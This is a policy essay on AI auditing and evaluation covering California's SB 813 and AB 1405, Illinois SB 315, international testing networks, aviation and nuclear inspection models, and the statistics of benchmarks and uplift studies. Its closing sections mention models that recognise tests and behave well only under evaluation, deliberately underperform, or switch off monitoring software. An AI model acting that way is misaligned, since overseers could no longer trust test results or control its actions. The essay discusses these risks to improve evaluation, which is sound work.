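The agency must publish its application requirements and the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether applicants can assess risk, have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest, and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing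 AI companies.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rule stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an IVO may still go easy on a developer in the hope of another contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to move towards funding that doesn't come directly from the companies they audit. They note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each.

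The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The grounds it has to consider are:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
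- lapses in cybersecurity

Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, the first no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and discloses any changes to its application, and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. An IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. The law doesn't require the report to include audit results, so legislators may not learn what the audits found.

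Developers can build or sell a model in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. A company that expects to do badly on the pathogen requirement can therefore avoid an audit.

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could use a favourable audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still find it liable. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. Developers therefore have a modest reason to seek an audit. The law offers no comparable help to auditors, who may turn down the riskiest models because a developer with far more money could sue them over a damaging report.

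### What the bill lost

In 2025, an early version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits over injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their models. Legislators were right to drop this protection. As Brundage and colleagues argue, almost everyone would be worse off if companies got broad immunity in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

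By the summer of 2026 the bill centred on a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member body that would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that did substantially better. The advanced standard would have included whether a system's risk was appropriate given how likely and severe the possible harms were. At this stage McNerney also agreed to add the clause about audits as evidence in court.

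The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, infrastructure and every other use of AI. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that California would add to the states' conflicting rules. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards. The Assembly eventually removed the commission and the two kinds of standard, and the Senate accepted its amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August.

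The Chamber had a point about the size of the commission, but the final law gives nobody the job of writing a safety standard. It also leaves out two essential parts of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the outcome set by the government and the obligation to hire a regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the outcome to keep competition among regulators from rewarding leniency. In California, each IVO proposes its own metrics, and developers can choose the IVO whose metrics suit them.

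### AB 1405 and the Illinois law

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The register mainly covers auditors' conduct, whereas IVO designation is a judgement about their expertise.

According to CalMatters, the bill as it stood in June 2026 barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, auditing a company in which they had an interest likely to impair their objectivity, or retaliating against whistleblowers on their staff. The state could remove an auditor who broke these rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. *AB 1405* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year.

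A register was a practical first step. California legislators had repeatedly proposed mandatory AI audits, including in an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, but no such requirement had passed. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said the field lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. A register addresses part of that complaint and makes a later audit requirement easier to defend.

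Illinois has made audits compulsory even though AI auditing is not yet an established profession. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, while the public gets a summary.

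The Illinois law mainly requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised an uplift study and then skipped it, an auditor should find out, and the Attorney General could too. But if the framework allowed a tenfold increase in a novice's chance of success, the auditor would have to report that a company within that limit had complied. The federal draft by Trahan and Obernolte would go further by having auditors also assess twice a year whether a developer's framework was adequate, though they would still need some basis for deciding what "adequate" means.

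### The model from accounting

A week after Newsom signed the California bills, Gadinis pointed to the same gap. California had registered the inspectors, he wrote, "But what are they inspecting against?" He thinks companies already have many of the internal procedures they need, such as safety frameworks and review committees, but that outsiders have no reason to trust those procedures until somebody independent checks them.

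He proposes a written standard modelled on international accounting rules. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. For its first quarter-century it was what Gadinis calls "a club", until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the profession gave up control of the board that wrote the standards. Board members had to leave their firms and work full-time, and a separate foundation that they did not control paid them. Since 2009 securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, have sat on a monitoring board that can veto appointments but has no say over the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards.

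The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in the United States has a similar design. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that the SEC recognises FASB's rules as "generally accepted" after determining that the board meets conditions set by law. FASB is private, but its standards matter because the SEC makes listed companies follow them. An AI standards board would need similar backing from a public regulator. In the United States that regulator would probably be an agency under the President's control, so the board would be less exposed to politics than CAISSI but not fully protected from it.

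The separation of 2001 is worth copying because it dealt with a problem that the companies' planned standards authority would share. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic start such a body, a regulator could refuse to recognise its standards until the people who write them leave the companies and somebody else pays them. But the accountants took 28 years to separate, and did so only because the SEC had something they wanted.

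The analogy is weaker for the content of the standard. Many accounting rules are conventions. Companies can spread the cost of a machine over its life in several reasonable ways, and investors benefit when everyone uses the same one because they can then compare accounts. A limit on uplift is different because a model's danger doesn't depend on how many developers adopt the limit. If they all agree on a limit that is too high, they will all release dangerous models.

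Accountants can also check much of their work against physical and financial facts, such as the stock in a warehouse or the balance a bank reports for an account. Even so, auditors approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Auditors of frontier AI models have no comparable facts to check against, so they have to infer what a model could do for a determined novice from tests that may have missed its best performance.

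### What auditors can inspect against now

The accounting profession has already settled some questions about how an audit should work. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that an existing international standard, ISAE 3000, covers how professionals should give assurance on subjects other than past financial information. BABL AI, which audits AI systems itself, thinks the hard part is deciding which criteria to use when assessing them.

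For now, auditors mostly have to inspect developers against the developers' own claims and promises. They can check whether a company ran the tests it described, left out unfavourable results, followed its release rules, and gave customers the same model it had tested. They can also check compliance with management standards and the procedural requirements of laws such as SB 315. This work is useful even without agreement on an acceptable level of risk, and it would expose a company that misled the public.

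A company with low standards could still pass an audit by being honest about them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier audits. They want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and decide what counts as success, which would stop a developer from limiting an audit to easy tests. But two auditors could then reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the developer might hire the more lenient one next time. As a safeguard, Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

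A precise standard can be quick to write. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese one for generative AI services, under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. An auditor could easily check both figures, but they don't show how much a novice could learn from the answers the model does give.

Until uplift is easier to measure, auditors could report how much uplift they found, how uncertain the figure is and how they obtained it, without passing or failing the model. An independent board like the one Gadinis wants could turn the most reliable methods into a common test. Hadfield and Clark are right that a public authority should set the limit, since the people exposed to the danger did not choose the auditor or the board. SB 813 leaves California without anyone to set it, and the first IVOs may not have to report on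 their methods until 2029.

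## The case for international bodies

Advocates of international bodies want governments to test AI models together, or at least to use the same methods, so that each can rely on the others' results. California's audit laws don't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model for anyone to download, and a test in London helps a hospital in Nairobi only if someone there hears about the result and believes it. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

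Sharing tests would also save scarce staff time. If ten governments each repeated the eight-week laboratory trial of novices, they would need ten laboratories and ten teams of biologists. A second team may catch the first one's mistakes, but ten teams are unnecessary. Countries without an institute would gain most. After AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

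CAISI's duty to promote American industry gives foreign governments a reason to doubt its results. Results that Kenya, Japan and France had helped produce would be harder to dismiss. Even Hassabis, who wants to start with an American body, hopes it will lead to shared international standards.

### The network of government institutes

Governments already have a small international organisation for AI safety, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the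 UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic subjects, on tasks in several languages, and on answering questions about a text without inventing anything. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

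The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models' safeguards worked in different languages. Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the automated grader's reliability also varied by language. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could easily miss such weaknesses. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant.

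The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The testers focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the models' scores. None of the three exercises measured uplift, so the network has not yet tried the kind of study needed for the pathogen requirement.

In February 2026 the members published eight practices they agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Evaluators should:

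- decide what a test is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state uncertainties and test under realistic conditions
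- consider different languages and cultures

The list is sensible, but few competent testers would object to any of it. Members had not settled five harder questions. One was whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The others were what to do first with limited money, which details to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. By July the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had each published a paper on one of these questions, but none was on risk models or templates.

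The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), addresses the problem testers met in the first exercise. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may word the prompts differently for each model if they want to find out the most it can do. The members plan to write about agents next.

### Britain and America test Kimi K3

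Two experienced institutes, AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after the model launched. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so companies had a few days to prepare before attackers could download the model.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code it chose on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

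The institutes also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. NIST cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 also limited which tests the institutes could run.

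Cooperation was easy in this case because the model was Chinese and neither government needed its developer's help. UK AISI says the two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. But in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies" (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

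*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. As a result, AISI can lose early access to the most important models at the request of another member's government, even though it coordinates the network.

### What aviation and nuclear inspectors may do

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation and nuclear energy because their makers are held to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Proposals for a stronger AI body usually borrow from the international agencies in those two fields.

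The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports, but national authorities issue the certificates. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must recognise each other's certificates if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's. ICAO's auditors inspect the national authorities. With a government's agreement, they can read its laws and files, interview its officials, and visit airlines and airports to see how well it supervises them. They can publish a "significant safety concern", but they can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or withdraw a licence.

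When a country fails an international audit, other governments can penalize it. After auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation authority in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded its own rating of Thailand. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify countries' oversight of AI and other countries would restrict trade with those that failed.

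AI has no equivalent of aviation's duty to recognise foreign certificates or its threat to refuse landing. Most countries also have no authority that licenses frontier models, so an AI version of ICAO would have little to audit. Even with a treaty, a threat to exclude companies from a country's market would work better against those that sell access to their models than against those that publish the weights, which people can download without permission.

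The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more intrusive powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and accept inspections of it. Inspectors can check the records, measure and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can also visit other places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

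Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still can't force their way into a site, seize material or punish anyone, and a country can reject individual inspectors. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002.

No international body that tests AI has the IAEA's standing legal right to enter a site and check what is there. The European Commission can demand access to a model sold in the EU, but its authority comes from EU law and covers only that market. A treaty could give an AI agency the right to test models, read training records and visit data centres without negotiating with the developer each time.

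The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and plans inspections to detect the loss of that much. Inspectors couldn't detect the copying of an AI model's weights this way, because nothing would be missing from the original. They could instead count the specialised chips needed for large training runs, but they would still have to test the model to learn what it can do.

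The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. If an AI treaty gave the leading AI powers the same exemption, it would not require inspections in the United States or China, where almost all frontier models are developed.

### The calls from Bridgetown and Paris

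At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for AI risk backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic rules for oversight. He also wanted countries to tell each other about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

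Many governments are interested. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will inherit the deadline. The main request in the summit's Call to Action is for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. That would help more countries take part in testing, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to inspect a model.

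The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed two weeks earlier at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, has fewer supporters, but they include some leading developers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Sakana AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with a list from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. The text was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra countries.

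The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The signatories promise to work towards common technical standards and evaluation methods, and mention a role for NAAIMES. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Outsiders will be able to check whether they keep that promise. The commitment to outside testing is weaker, since developers need only support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no shared limit on risk.

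### China's standards committee

TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works closely with China's internet regulator, is the main author of the country's AI safety standards. It wrote the rule that a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Their subjects include discrimination and privacy violations, but also content that conflicts with "core socialist values". A foreign government could adopt the method of counting refusals without adopting that list. But the method is poorly suited to the open models that Chinese companies publish, because users can remove the safeguards.

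TC260's work on frontier risks is more recent and less precise. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of advanced AI and that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. American and British testers have similar worries. But the framework is guidance and sets no level of uplift at which a developer must stop.

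### Rivalry, secrecy and weak compromises

The rivalry between the United States and China is the biggest obstacle to a global body. American officials don't treat even the existing network as neutral. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre says it takes part to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would be very unlikely to join on those terms.

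Supporters can reply that rivals have built such bodies before. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the IAEA during the Cold War, and ICAO worked for decades before the Soviet Union joined in 1970. The ICAO precedent is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union's absence did little to endanger passengers elsewhere, whereas anyone can download a Chinese model. Still, neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to make a pathogen. They could begin by comparing how they test models for that risk, without showing each other the models.

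Secrecy is a more practical problem. Sensitive tests and results are more likely to leak when more governments hold them. The Canadian institute's answer, as AISI summarises it, is to publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and working jailbreaks. This should be enough for other testers to judge whether a study was sound. A government that suspects the testers of lying would still need to send its own experts to watch.

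Critics also expect a body with many members to agree only on weak rules. The network's list of eight practices gives them some support, because it contains no numerical limits even though the ten members who produced it are friendly. Defenders answer that international rules can be a minimum, as ICAO's are, with countries free to set stricter ones. But a weak minimum can do harm under trade law. If governments recognised a lax limit on uplift as the relevant international standard, a country that wanted a tighter one might have to show that the agreed limit was ineffective or inappropriate.

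That risk is a reason to agree on methods before limits. If several institutes can run the same uplift study and get similar results, countries can use the same evidence even if the more cautious ones set lower thresholds. A common limit would then matter most for models with open weights, which no country can keep out on its own.

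## Can safety be measured well enough to set a standard?

Governments can agree on how to measure safety before they set limits only if good methods exist, and many researchers doubt that they do. These researchers expect a standard written now to make bad tests hard to replace. Developers would train their models to pass, regulators would rely on the results, and anyone who knew the tests were poor would have to persuade a committee to change them. Other researchers think agreeing on tests improves measurement, because people have to run the same test many times to find its flaws.

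NIST's work on biometrics supports the view that safety can be measured well enough to set a standard. The agency began measuring automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, according to an older NIST draft on AI measurement. It later tested face recognition programs from many companies on photographs the companies had never seen. The best program failed in about 4% of searches in 2014 and about 0.2% in 2018. Better algorithms produced the improvement, but buyers could trust the results because every program took the same test.

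The sceptics can point to Volkswagen. Until 2015, software in many of the company's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only while the test lasted. The test followed the same precise procedure every time, which made it easy to detect. NIST's draft also rejects the idea of a single meaningful metric for all of AI.

Face recognition tests can be scored against known answers because somebody knows who is in each photograph. Some tests of frontier models also have known answers, but a test of whether a model would betray its users does not. A standard could therefore make sense for tests with known answers and be premature for those without them.

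### What makes an evaluation valid

An evaluation is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends that evaluators first define the ability they want to measure, often called the "construct". The government institutes' guidance starts the same way. Under the NIST draft, evaluators should then document whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

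For the pathogen requirement, the thing to measure is a novice's success in a laboratory, and a written virology test may be a poor proxy for it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that one leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. But novices who used models of the same generation in a real laboratory finished the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

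Test conditions should also resemble real use, but this can conflict with keeping the test secure. The NIST draft treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model may look up the answers. But a tester who cuts off the internet removes a tool that almost every real user would have.

To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers must also make a full effort to draw it out, which evaluators call elicitation. An attacker may spend months on prompts and tools, so a tester who spends an afternoon will underestimate the danger. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes elicitation experiments for this reason. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests, 80 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one.

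Judging reliability also requires repeating tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, points out that two agents with the same average score can fail in very different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, which users can then avoid giving it, while the other fails unpredictably. Average scores also hide severity, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database both count as one failure. The researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, although accuracy rose steadily.

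Five trials per task may be enough for some purposes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a statistical method whose estimates from five trials per task closely track those from 80. Such methods make repeated testing more practical, but they depend on assumptions about how success rates vary between tasks, which evaluators have to check on each new benchmark.

According to NIST's draft, automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well when people take part, as in an uplift study.

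### What a score of 80% shows

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

This calculation treats the 200 questions as a random sample of all the similar questions someone could have asked. That assumption is the subject of NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear whether they mean "benchmark accuracy" or "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar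 questions.

If the model in the example gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 5.5 points. A clear difference between two models' benchmark scores can therefore be weak evidence that one is better at the underlying skill. Safety testers usually need the generalized figure, because attackers aren't limited to the 200 questions on the test. The uncertainty may be even larger than 5.5 points, since people who write benchmarks rarely draw their questions at random.

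NIST also demonstrates a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimates them together with the models' abilities. NIST tried this with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. When the method's assumptions held, it often gave narrower margins of error than a simple average. The difficulty estimates can also reveal faulty questions, such as one where every strong model is marked wrong because the answer key has an error.

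The method can also separate variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions, neither of which shows in an average score. A set of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on a test of logical validity. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more between questions than on the logic test. A regulator would want to know which pattern a safety test shows, because a developer can more easily fix a weakness that always appears on the same questions than one that appears intermittently.

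Margins of error also affect how a standard should word its limits. Say a standard prohibits scores above 75% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a model scores 72% on 200 questions. The margin of error gives a range of about 66% to 78%, so the result does not establish that the model is under the limit. The model would fail if the standard required the developer to show that the whole range is below 75%, but it would pass if the standard required the regulator to show that the whole range is above 75%.

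### How many clean trials make a failure rare

Some failures, such as an agent switching off the software that monitors it, are so serious that they should almost never happen. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

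If an AI system completes 100 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Even that rate may be too high, because an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

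Software can easily run 30,000 short questions, but not 30,000 tasks that each take an agent hours. Making the trials independent is harder. A tester could reach 30,000 by writing 100 scenarios and having a computer reword each one 300 times, but a model that behaves well in one version of a scenario will probably behave well in most of the others. In the worst case, the tester has learned about only 100 situations and can rule out only failure rates above 3%.

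The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation in the test, so we can learn little from thirty thousand polite requests about how a model responds to a determined attacker.

### Uplift studies

Uplift studies avoid some of these problems because they measure people directly, but "uplift" has no agreed technical meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a primary term because it does not specify a study's design, the quantity the study estimates, or the direction of the effect.

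The main practical difficulty is finding enough participants. The number needed in each group, or "arm", depends on the success rate without the model, *p*₁, the rate with it, *p*₂, and their average, *p̄*:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% "power", meaning it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 20% to 35%, the formula gives 138 people in each arm, or 276 in total. The table shows how quickly the number changes.

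| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 39 |
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 20% | 27.5% | About 505 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |

The last row is relevant to the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers expected 18.8% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models, so they planned for about 75 people in each arm. The tasks proved much harder than expected. Only 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 with language models (5.2%) completed them.

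The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. If a standard had allowed "no more than double", this trial could not have shown whether the models met it, even though it was the largest of its kind. If the limit had been "no more than ten percentage points", the same data would probably have shown that the models met it, because the increase was estimated to be at most about seven points. Whether a study can show that a model meets a standard can therefore depend on whether the standard limits a ratio or a difference.

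The researchers learned more from partial progress. Novices with models were ahead of those without at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days earlier. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the uncertainty range included no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

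Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The two studies used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. Both are competent studies, so a developer could cite one for a reassuring number and a campaigner could cite the other for an alarming one.

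Both studies may understate what a more skilled user could achieve with the models. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for help. On the computer tasks, models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

Many other studies have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of studies since 2023, several with 8 to 30 participants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes another small study, in which 20 people had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-release version of a model called Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

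Beam's developer acknowledged that the study's results were not statistically significant but still concluded that neither model gives novices "material bio uplift". The data cannot support that conclusion. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true share could be as high as 39%. Nobody worked with the internet alone, so the study could not measure how much either model adds to what people can already find online. It did compare Beam with Kimi K3, which was already available, but it was too small to show whether Beam adds risk beyond that model.

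On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on SP 2400-801, its first draft guidance for these studies, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comments will show how far testers agree on the choices that differ between existing studies. Testers need a common comparison group, or some will measure uplift against a search engine and others against a rival model. They also need rules on how to train participants, how to count partial progress, and how many people a study must have before a developer can cite it as evidence of safety.

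Some researchers reject that last aim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how a model changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them because regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. The 21 steps in the laboratory trial show how useful description can be. But a body like the one Hassabis proposes would have to make a go/no-go decision, and a developer told to hold back a model would demand more than a description.

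### Saturation, leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Saturation makes the best models hard to tell apart and weakens tests of dangerous knowledge. A low score after proper elicitation is some reassurance that a model lacks an ability, but a near-perfect score shows only that the model has at least the ability tested. To find out how dangerous the model is, the developer then needs a harder test or a study with people.

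If a model has trained on a test's questions, its score partly measures memory, and people can find leaked questions too. In the study of computer-based tasks, a few participants came across questions from two public benchmarks, and the researchers ended data collection early for one of the benchmarks.

Testers can counter this by keeping the questions secret. On 27 July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that scores models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can contribute new datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them. A public technical standard could specify how testers must write, check, grade and retire questions while keeping the questions themselves secret, much as driving tests have public rules for setting and marking but don't tell candidates the route.

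Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models often detect that they may be under evaluation. A model that behaves well only under evaluation could complete 30,000 trials without a failure and still fail regularly in use. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

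This problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model could deliberately do badly on a biology test, but testers can retrain it to try harder, or check whether people who use it succeed at real tasks. Testers checking whether a model deceives its users need to know what it does when it has no reason to think it is being watched. More realistic scenarios help, and so does reading the model's reasoning, if that reasoning is honest. But no one has shown how to confirm that a capable model has mistaken a test for real use.

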